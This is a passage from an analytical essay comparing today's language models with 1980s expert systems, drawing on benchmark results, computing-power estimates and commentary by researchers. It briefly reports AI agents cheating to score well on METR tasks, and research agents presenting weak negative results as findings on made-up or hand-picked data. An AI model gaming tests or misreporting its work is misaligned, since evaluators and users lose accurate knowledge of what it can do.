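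The higher score is more than a trick, because players normally remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move is at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings open to all customers, as long as the tester reports them and their cost, but rules out any harness built for the benchmark.

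The Decoder describes an experiment with Duke University in which Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had written for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness was in effect a small expert system, and it was as brittle as the old ones.

Astra needed no such help. ARC Prize found that it kept track of each game in a shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze-solving program for a game with guards, then extended the program to handle their patrols. Astra worked out rules of this kind for games it had just encountered, whereas people at Digital Equipment had spent years supplying them to XCON.

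### What the new scores are evidence of

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization". The organization had expected even a model that could finish the games to need many more actions than a person. But with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI. The games are small, their rules never change and each has a definite goal. Real work often has none of these features. Counting actions also leaves out everything a model learned in training, which Chollet's definition includes in the denominator. People bring a lifetime of experience to the games too, but no company has prepared them for the test.

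Some of the recent gains may come from such preparation. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model whose developers could have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 while building it. The Decoder compares Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, where it improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, since it came out even later.

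Astra's gains also looked smaller on broader tests. According to TNW, it scored 61 on an index of many benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, although it scored eight times as high as that model on ARC-AGI-3. The firm has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and Astra shared first place on the 7 September version, so the old index may have been too easy to show the improvement. Even so, an eightfold gain on one test of general ability need not mean a similar gain elsewhere.

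ARC-AGI-3 is still much better evidence than chess was. Deep Blue's builders could win with a machine that only played chess because they knew the game in advance and had years to prepare. Nobody has shown that a narrow system can do well on private games its builders have never seen, and the harness in the Duke experiment could not do well on even one. A system is therefore much more likely to score high if it can learn new things in general than if it can't, at least for small worlds with fixed rules.

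It is harder to say how much of the distance to general AI this covers. ARC Prize says its benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between current systems and AGI, and designs each version around what the latest models can't yet do. The first version lasted about five years before a model scored above 75%, the second less than a year and a half, and the third was at 62.7% within six months. Developers are evidently getting faster at closing gaps once a test exists for them. But the benchmarks can't measure how many gaps remain untested, and ARC Prize is still working out how to measure open-ended innovation.

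## Did early AI lack computing power or the right methods?

Today's models use different methods from MYCIN and XCON, and vastly more computing power. If early AI failed mainly because its computers were too slow, its failures are a poor guide to today's systems, but if researchers lacked the right ideas, the same could happen again even with more computing power. The two explanations are hard to separate because computers and methods improved over the same decades.

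### Thirty years at one MIPS

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that slow computers had held AI back. By his account, general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still had only about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), which he considered barely enough for an insect.

The computers AI researchers used got cheaper instead of faster. In the 1970s almost all of them worked on PDP-10s, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought VAXes for $100,000 each, and by mid-decade a researcher could have a Sun-3 workstation for about $10,000. Both ran at about 1 MIPS, as did a $1,000 personal computer in 1990. Money was short and the field was growing, so labs spent the savings on more machines. Moravec adds that researchers had got used to 1 MIPS, and some felt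 that it ought to be enough.

After 1990 the computing power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work well. If Moravec is right, the disappointments of the previous three decades repeatedly tested what a very slow computer can do, so someone who counts trials by the computation available to each program would find almost no new ones in that period.

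Chess was the main exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, and over forty years the number of move sequences a program could explore rose ten-million-fold. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and finds that heavy spending on computing power improved results in all five. But people tend to spend heavily on computing power where they expect it to help, as oil companies do when they rent supercomputers, so the success of these fields doesn't show that the rest of AI would have gained as much.

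### From the retina to the brain

To estimate how much computing power a human-level machine would need, Moravec started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion, which robot vision programs also do. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and a program needs about 100 instructions per point:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

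The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

The result depends heavily on scaling by size. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate.

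Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so matching Deep Blue would have taken such a program about 3 million MIPS. That is 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with 1/30 efficiency. But he had no independent way to measure Kasparov's efficiency. If the figure for Deep Blue had been 1 million MIPS, an efficiency of 1/100 would have sounded just as plausible.

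### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, known for his work on programs that learn by trial and error, draws a related conclusion from seventy years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that can use more and more computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. He names two such methods, search and learning.

In his account, researchers keep choosing the wrong methods because they treat the available computing power as fixed. It is roughly fixed over a project of a few years, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the subject. This helps at first, but the gains stop. Meanwhile computers get much faster, and someone overtakes the hand-built program with a simpler one that makes better use of the extra computing power.

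Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Early vision programs looked for edges or for shapes built from cylinders, and neural networks later did much better with far less built-in knowledge. When Deep Blue won at chess by searching, the researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were, he writes, "not good losers" and said that brute force wasn't a general strategy.

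Deep Blue is an imperfect example because its builders also put in a good deal of chess knowledge by hand, and Sutton picked cases in which search or learning had won. But expert systems and Cyc, which he doesn't mention, fit his pattern quite well. His lesson also doesn't imply that early AI lacked only computing power, since more of it helped only the programs that could use it.

### Chess programs on old and new computers

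Chess lets us separate the effects of computing power and methods by experiment, because a modern program can run at the speed of an old computer and an old program can run on a modern one. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered a prize for such experiments. He wanted to know how much of the progress came from faster computers, how much from better software, and how much from software better adapted to faster computers.

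In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well modern chess software would play on old hardware. He took Stockfish 8, a strong program without a neural network, and simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions it could examine. After running 10,000 simulated games against slower copies of the program and older programs, he estimated that Stockfish 8 would match Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). An ordinary desktop computer could run at that speed in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. His follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, estimated that the program would have been rated about 3,000 on a typical PC of 1997.

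Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because Deep Blue did most of its work on special chips, and Hippke's estimate of modern software's advantage is lower, at a factor of 100 to 1,000. Either way, Moravec's check on his brain estimate no longer works, because a computer can now play chess as well as Kasparov with less power than the 100 MIPS at which Moravec rated a robot equal to a housefly.

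This may be weaker evidence than it looks that early chess programmers lacked ideas rather than computers. Christiano points out that some of a modern program's knowledge comes from running very large numbers of games on powerful machines. A programmer in 1994 could have run Stockfish 8 but would have struggled to develop it. Hippke also left the memory at its modern size, which he admits may be unrealistic for very old computers.

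*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the opposite experiment. Hippke ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a recent Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that a fast computer alone doesn't make an old program play as well as a modern one, but the match was too one-sided to measure the difference in strength.

Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The old one needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good desktop computer rose about eightfold. The 32-fold software gain is five doublings and the eightfold hardware gain is three, so software accounts for five of the eight doublings, or 62%. Hippke's own calculation, based on ratings, puts software's share at 50–70%. He tested only fast games. The newer version also has a small neural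 network, so part of the gain comes from a change of method.

Neural networks also show why Christiano wanted to separate out adaptation. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, performed worse on slow machines than Stockfish 8. It needed about twice as much computing power to reach a rating of 3,000, not counting training. A researcher comparing the two approaches in the 1990s would have correctly judged neural networks to be worse on the computers of the time.

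### Neural networks and hand-written rules

Moravec describes a similar change in programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, good programs relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. Speech recognition changed similarly. In 1992 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II on a workstation with special circuits, which together provided about 115 MIPS, after training it on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers.

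No experiment on neural networks is as clean as Hippke's on chess, but the history suggests that early networks mainly lacked computing power and data. AlexNet used a type of network and a training method that researchers already had in the 1980s. Its builders improved some of the techniques, but they also had over a million labelled photographs and graphics chips fast enough to train the network on them.

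Early computers lacked the power to train large language models. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations. If we treat an operation as one instruction, a computer running one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) would have needed about three billion years, and one of the fastest supercomputers of 1998, at 3 million MIPS, about a thousand years. Training such a model in a year at 1 MIPS would have required methods three billion times as efficient. The modest results of neural networks in the 1980s are therefore weak evidence about what the approach could do.

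Expert systems had a different problem, which was that people had to enter and update their knowledge by hand. DEC manufactured computers, so XCON is unlikely to have been held back by a lack of them, but people still had to keep rewriting its rules. A faster machine would have shortened the long waits for MYCIN's users, but it would not have added any rules about infections. Cyc is the best test because work on it began in 1984 and continued until long after computers had become thousands of times faster, and people were still entering its knowledge by hand.

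Slow computers may, however, explain why so many researchers chose rules. Moravec observes that at 1 MIPS, carefully hand-crafted programs gave the best results. Nobody in 1980 could have trained a program on a library of text. Interviewing specialists was therefore a sensible way to build something useful, even though more computing power could not later fix the method's flaws.

### Does learning only move the human work elsewhere?

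A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still putting a great deal of ingenuity into AI, only in different places. Image-recognition networks work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton had acknowledged this design as one of the few things built into modern vision systems. Brooks added that for most problems, a person has to design a suitable network and a way of training it.

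He also thinks that labelling training pictures builds in knowledge. As an example of what networks fail to learn, he mentions one that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network had not learned to tell an object's true colour from its colour under a particular light. He argues that preparing enough pictures to teach it this would build in knowledge as much as programming the ability directly would.

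Brooks is right that the human work did not disappear, since people had to label the photographs used to train AlexNet. But the new work avoids the difficulty that held up expert systems. DEC's specialists could recognise a faulty configuration but could not list all the rules it broke. A person labelling photographs only has to recognise a dog, not explain how. A good network design can also be used for many tasks, unlike a rule about disk drives.

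He also objected that training would be too expensive for individuals and even large university departments, that a self-driving car's computers use 2,500 watts while the brain uses 20, and that chips were improving more slowly. These are good reasons to doubt that the approach can continue without heavy spending and energy use, but they do not show that it was wrong about the past.

### Why brain comparisons forecast badly

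Even if computing power held early AI back, a forecaster may not be able to tell how much is enough. Yudkowsky (2021) argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through an imaginary conversation with Moravec, set in 1988. The fictional Moravec estimates that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the real Moravec's 1998 estimate, and expects human-level AI in about 2010. Some readers think this misrepresents the real Moravec's 1988 book and that he meant a later date.

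Yudkowsky says that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available in each year;
- how much people know about building AI in each year;
- how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters can graph the supply of computing power, but they know very little about how fast knowledge of AI will improve or how much computing power general AI would require at a given level of knowledge. As knowledge improves, the required computing power falls, and at some point it will meet the rising supply. Moravec's method assumes that they will meet at about the computing power of a human brain, but Yudkowsky sees no reason why they should. He notes that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would have predicted general AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

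Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec reasonably answers that evolution produced the brain without foresight, so engineers with as much computing power as the brain should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that by the same argument, supercomputers should already match the vision and agility of spiders.

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS also covers only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to create one. A computer that fast would take about 32 years to perform the operations used to train GPT-3. The date he predicted could therefore be wrong even if his estimate of the brain's computing power is right.

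Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast was a more careful attempt of this kind, since it estimated training costs and allowed for better algorithms. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thinks it has held up better than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky had predicted that a large change of approach would make such calculations meaningless, and Alexander thinks no such change had come. But Cotra's main error was in estimating how quickly algorithms would improve, which is part of one of the two factors Yudkowsky had called unknown. A later version of her model with updated figures gives a date of 2030, which nobody can check yet.

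### How much recent progress comes from better methods?

Alexander quotes Epoch AI's estimates that the computation used to train leading models grew 3.6-fold a year, while better algorithms made each unit of computation 3.0 times as useful each year. Together, these gains increased effective computation almost elevenfold a year. Measured in doublings, about 54% of this growth came from added computation and 46% from better algorithms.

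Those figures look more precise than they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

where *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the methods and training data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share the same methods and data. Any further improvement over time then counts as a rise in *b*.

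Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given score falls sixfold a year. If a model needed 600 units last year, an equally capable one needs 100 this year. But the answer depends heavily on which family supplies *k*:

| Family used to estimate *k* | Yearly fall in computation needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

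The range runs from a factor of 1, meaning methods did not improve, to a fiftyfold improvement a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

Their paper also allows a rough estimate of how much of the total progress came from methods. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on its capability scale. With computation held fixed, better methods and data alone would have added about 0.3 points a year, or 55% of the total gain, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5 points (18% to 91%). This evidence therefore doesn't establish whether recent progress came mostly from bigger computers or mostly from better methods and data.

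The model also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. But Leela Chess Zero did relatively better on faster computers, and some improvements to language models may likewise help only in very large training runs. If so, their benefit depends partly on the extra computation, and no single percentage can separate the contribution of better methods from that of computing power.

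All these estimates describe improvements within one approach, neural networks trained on large amounts of data. There is no similar figure for the change from hand-written rules to learning, because no amount of computing power would have enabled XCON to write an essay. If general AI needs another change that large, the recent rate of algorithmic progress is of little use for predicting when that change will come.

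## Are large language models repeating the history of expert systems?

Large language models can write about almost any subject without anyone first giving them rules for it. But people who think history is repeating itself point mainly to how the models behave on unfamiliar problems and how much human work still goes into each new skill.

| | Expert systems | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
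| Source of knowledge | Rules that people wrote after interviewing specialists | Mostly text from the internet, plus examples and practice tasks that people prepare |
| Adding a new field | A new set of rules | Often nothing; for skilled work, more examples and practice tasks |
| Outside familiar cases | Abrupt failure without warning | Often a good answer, sometimes a confident wrong one |
| Upkeep | Staff rewrote rules one by one | Developers retrain or replace the whole model |
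| Learning after deployment | None | Within a session only, with few exceptions |
| Hardware | Special workstations, overtaken by cheaper general ones | Special chips from some of the world's richest companies |
| Paying use | Single tasks, such as configuring DEC's computers | Many fields, with programming the clearest success |

For general AI, the most important difference is the cost of extending a system to a new field. Senator recalls that selling empty expert-system shells was not a viable business in the 1980s, because acquiring the knowledge was most of the cost and customers wanted it included. A language model, by contrast, comes with a great deal of knowledge about medicine, law and computers, and the same model serves customers in all three.

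Senator adds that nobody has curated this knowledge, so some of it may be wrong. It is also spread over billions of weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and people can hardly inspect them. A doctor who doubted MYCIN, by contrast, could type WHY and read the rule.

*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, has a similar table for AI in general. Haigh finds that in both eras AI was heavily hyped and needed the fastest computers, and people called unrelated techniques "AI". The differences he lists include who pays, how knowledge gets into the system and whether anyone uses it outside a laboratory. His similarities are mostly about how people promote AI, and his differences are mostly about how it works, so the comparison is better evidence of another cycle of hype than of another technical dead end.

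### Failures outside familiar cases

Haigh tested ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem, a well-known game-show puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, and ChatGPT explained this correctly.

Haigh then changed a word or two in six different ways, each time so that swapping no longer improved the odds. ChatGPT recommended swapping every time. In one version there were only two doors, and the host had already revealed a goat behind the one the contestant had not picked. The car had to be behind the contestant's door, but ChatGPT still advised swapping it for the goat.

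This closely resembles the skin-disease program that diagnoses a rusty car. In both cases, the program applies a solution that is correct elsewhere to a problem it doesn't fit. But Haigh published his results in February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Repeating stock answers doesn't easily explain GPT-6 Astra's success at games it had never encountered.

The strongest recent evidence of failure comes from tasks that have no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for running experiments and full access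 to the web. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets that the agents had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both exceeded the length limit for papers. The authors repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and almost all the failures recurred.

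These failures don't look much like the brittleness of expert systems. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They had a warning that expert systems lacked, but used it badly. That is a failure of judgement, which might be easier to fix than brittleness. The same model also did the engineering for two different research projects without anyone writing rules for either.

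Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, so it is reasonable to treat the result as a finding about mid-2026 models.

Two of the researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, have also worked on measuring agents' reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose an assistant books 95% of trips correctly. If all its mistakes are on group bookings, a company can give those to a person and trust the assistant with the rest. If the mistakes could be in any booking, someone has to check them all, and the assistant saves much less work.

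### Training environments as knowledge engineering

After a model has learned from text, its developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes behavior that led to high scores more likely. Developers call the task and its scoring program an environment. For example, an environment might be a copy of a shopping website, with a program that checks whether the model ordered the right item.

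In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) describes developers paying doctors and other specialists to write questions and worked answers, and building exact copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon. He compares this work to knowledge engineering, calling it "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", except that the experts now supply examples of their reasoning instead of rules. He puts the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each, mostly from AI developers as far as he can tell. If these are yearly figures, the companies' combined annual revenue is about ten times what Cyc cost over forty years.

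Millidge argues that developers would not need so much of this material if their models had the learning ability that general AI requires. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and he doubts that the result would suddenly start to improve itself. The argument made him expect general AI somewhat later than he had before.

He admits that he has no detailed evidence for how much the data matter. His best example is that Qwen3 has almost the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to its training data. To settle the question, he suggests training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, using the same amount of computation. Epoch AI also thinks better data may account for most of the progress that people credit to algorithms, but considers the existing estimates very uncertain. According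 to Kourabi and Patel (2026), OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, most of the improvement from one to the next came from later training, which is where the environments are used.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, took up Millidge's comparison in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them to use Excel beforehand, and if they won't, general AI is not close. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to set up special training for every small part of their job, and repeat it for each laboratory that prepares its slides differently.

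Patel's dilemma is weaker than it looks, because the companies' spending on environments is only weak evidence about what they expect. A company that expects a much better learner in three years still wants to sell a product that can use Excel this year. Patel also accepts that it makes sense to teach every copy of a model the common tools in advance.

Patel gives the defenders' case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). They hope that practice on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will teach models general problem-solving skills, such as recovering from mistakes, that carry over to tasks not covered in training. Patel estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as people, but a developer trains a model once and spreads the expense over billions of sessions. In a reply to Patel's earlier essay, a reader who defends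 the *AI 2027* view argues that thousands of copies could gather experience together, so the group might learn a new job sooner than a person even if it needed a thousand times as much data.

Patel doubts that this will work for every skill. A developer can let a thousand agents attempt the same programming task on identical copies of the software, but can't replay an election or a court case a thousand times. He thinks this is also why models have been slow to learn to use computers, because a real online shop would block a thousand agents that kept testing its checkout. But this example is doubtful, since scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer use, roughly tripled during 2025.

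Large language models do resemble expert systems in how much human labour goes into them. But specialists no longer have to state their rules, only to provide examples or judge results. The comparison also depends on how far the training carries over to other tasks. XCON's rules never carried over to another field. Suppose a company spends $100 million on 1,000 training environments (invented numbers). If its model learns only those 1,000 tasks, each costs $100,000, and the company is building something like Cyc. If the model can then do 50,000 tasks, each costs $2,000.

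The evidence is mixed. Models now do well on games they have never seen, although developers may have trained them on similar ones. Patel cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model's performance may degrade on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it.

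### Learning after deployment

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks the more basic problem is that the models stop learning when their developers release them. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he objects that "the weights never change" while a model is in use. He finds it strange to claim PhD-level expertise for something that no longer learns. He considers language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and he estimates that language use is about a quarter of intelligence.

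Sutton says his 2019 essay owed at least as much to the earlier period of rule-based AI as to recent events. He now thinks language models are both a good and a bad example of its lesson, because they improved enormously by using more computation but depend on human text, which is finite and covers only a tiny part of the world.

Many developers hope to get past this limit with synthetic data, training material that programs generate. Sutton calls this "a big mistake". His former student Khurram Javed asks who would produce the data if all the companies' engineers went on holiday. To train a drone that steers by echoes, as a bat does, the engineers would first have to work out what data it needed, whereas an animal learns from its own experience. This is close to the old complaint about knowledge engineers. Sutton and Javed have a stake in the argument, since they have founded a company,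 Oak Lab, to build the alternative.

Defenders reply that a model can learn during a session without changing its weights. If people need six months to become useful in a job, perhaps a model could keep a record of six months' work and consult it. Patel's figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B show how expensive that would be. Its 70 billion weights take up 16 bits each, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words):

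70 billion × 16 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

During a session, the model's temporary record grows by 320 kilobytes per token, or about 35 million times as much. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so its record would take up 320 gigabytes. Engineers can compress such records, and Patel doubts that their size is the main obstacle.

Changing the weights instead is difficult because, as Javed explains, updating a whole model on a single example damages what it already knows. Developers therefore combine examples from many users. Cursor Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, does learn in use, but according to Patel it learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all for that one task. A single laboratory that wants a model to learn its method of preparing slides has far less data.

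Like language models, expert systems did not learn from use. Cyc's builders waited for it to start learning, but it never did. The similarity is only partial, because a language model can already use a laboratory's written instructions within a session without anyone rewriting them as rules. *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025) predicts that learning from experience as people do would require a new algorithm, whose arrival is much harder to predict than gains from adding computation. In December 2025, Patel guessed that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

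### Marcus's objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also doubts that language models will lead to general AI. Unlike Sutton, who wants to remove people from the process, Marcus wants to combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he argues that this advance is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because it isn't purely a language model. Leaked source code showed a 3,167-line component at its centre that he describes as classical symbolic AI. He concludes that Anthropic could not trust the model alone for exact results.

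If he is right, one of the most successful AI products contains some old-fashioned rules, though nearly all software contains if-then statements. In an expert system, the rules held the knowledge of the field, and XCON needed thousands of them for DEC's computers alone. Claude Code's 3,167 lines can't hold comparable knowledge of all the subjects people write software about, so most of that knowledge must come from the model.

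Marcus's main complaint is that the models are unreliable. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he told an audience in 2025 that for 25 years he had heard people promise to fix such problems the next year with a little more data. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that at an event that December he called the models useful but only a "dress rehearsal" for general AI.

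Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), argue that the term AGI has always meant flexible competence in new situations. They object that people now claim AGI has arrived on the basis of test scores, fluent writing and correct solutions to some open mathematical problems. They are right that scores on familiar tests can't establish generality. But an open problem has no known solution for the model to copy, so solving one is evidence of success on something new, though only within mathematics.

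### How the boom could end

Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, realism or explosion. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding disappears and researchers avoid the name, as happened with expert systems. In realism, expectations fall slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do, and it becomes one component of larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

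He hopes for realism and considers it by far the most likely, though he does not rule out explosion. He wrote this shortly after the release of GPT-5, before the results of 2026. He gives no method for telling in advance which ending will come, and his categories also depend on what people expected. The same model could lead to disillusionment if investors had expected general AI, and to realism if they had expected a good programming assistant.

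Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow in any case. In slides based on their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, its use in products, and its spread among users. He also warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the three stages with a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and the work of persuading law firms to adopt the tool.

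Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress as a ladder of generality, where each higher rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. By this measure, an expert-system shell was a step up from writing a whole program, and a language model is a much larger step up from a shell. Nobody knows how many rungs remain, and Narayanan and Kapoor think climbing them will take slow changes in products and institutions as well as better models.

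Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope". If models could do what skilled people do, he argues, companies would adopt them faster than they hire employees, because a model could read a company's files in minutes and a manager would know that each new copy was as good as the last. Doctors never adopted MYCIN despite its good advice, which suggests that a capable system can fail to spread. But MYCIN also supports Patel's argument, because a system as adaptable as a human assistant would have fetched the laboratory results itself instead of asking doctors to type them in.

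### What commercial success shows about generality

Today's boom is far larger than the one in the 1980s. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at over $252 billion in 2024. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold during 2025, to about $30 billion. But Marcus (2026) wrote in November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, that profits remained elusive because of price wars and training costs. He cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop, but that figure comes from a post on X, not from Anthropic.

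Senator cites a 2025 Stanford report that 78% of organisations used AI for at least one purpose, and an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. These figures can both be true, because a single use is enough for an organisation to be counted, and employees can keep using chatbots even if a trial fails. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimated in 2026 that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, but his company sells these models.

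Patel uses AI companies' revenue as evidence that their models aren't yet general. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he says the companies' revenue is four orders of magnitude smaller. On the figures above, the gap is closer to three, which is still about a thousandfold. He infers that the models can't yet do most of what these workers do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, that explains part of the gap. Low prices may also contribute, since a company that did a lawyer's work for a hundredth of the lawyer's fee would earn little from it.

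High revenue is also weak evidence that a system is general. XCON saved DEC tens of millions of dollars a year by doing one job. Suppose two AI companies each earn $30 billion, one entirely from programmers and the other from a hundred occupations. Only the second has shown that its product is useful in many fields. We would learn even more from what each company spent to extend its product to a new occupation, because that cost never fell for expert systems.

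Some people define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the money it can make. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in early 2026 that AGI had already arrived, meaning an agent that could create a billion-dollar app, even if the app soon faded. In the same interview, according to R&D World, he said 100,000 such agents would have zero chance of building Nvidia.

A collapse in AI investment would be just as hard to interpret. Haigh expects investors to be disappointed even if the technology lives up to the hype, because investors in the most fashionable industries usually are. Railways transformed the United States, but European investors had paid for far too many of them. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By early 2025 its sales and profits were higher, but it was no longer among the fifty most valuable companies.

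## Should the recent trend be expected to continue?

People who expect general AI soon often point to a graph that has risen steadily for years. It usually shows either METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take people, or Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. The professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model being tested attempts each task six times, and reviewers look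 for runs that scored well by cheating.

METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success on a task to the time a person needs to complete it. If a model succeeded on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon would be one hour and its 80% time horizon would be 12 minutes. These horizons measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works. Models typically finish several times faster than people.

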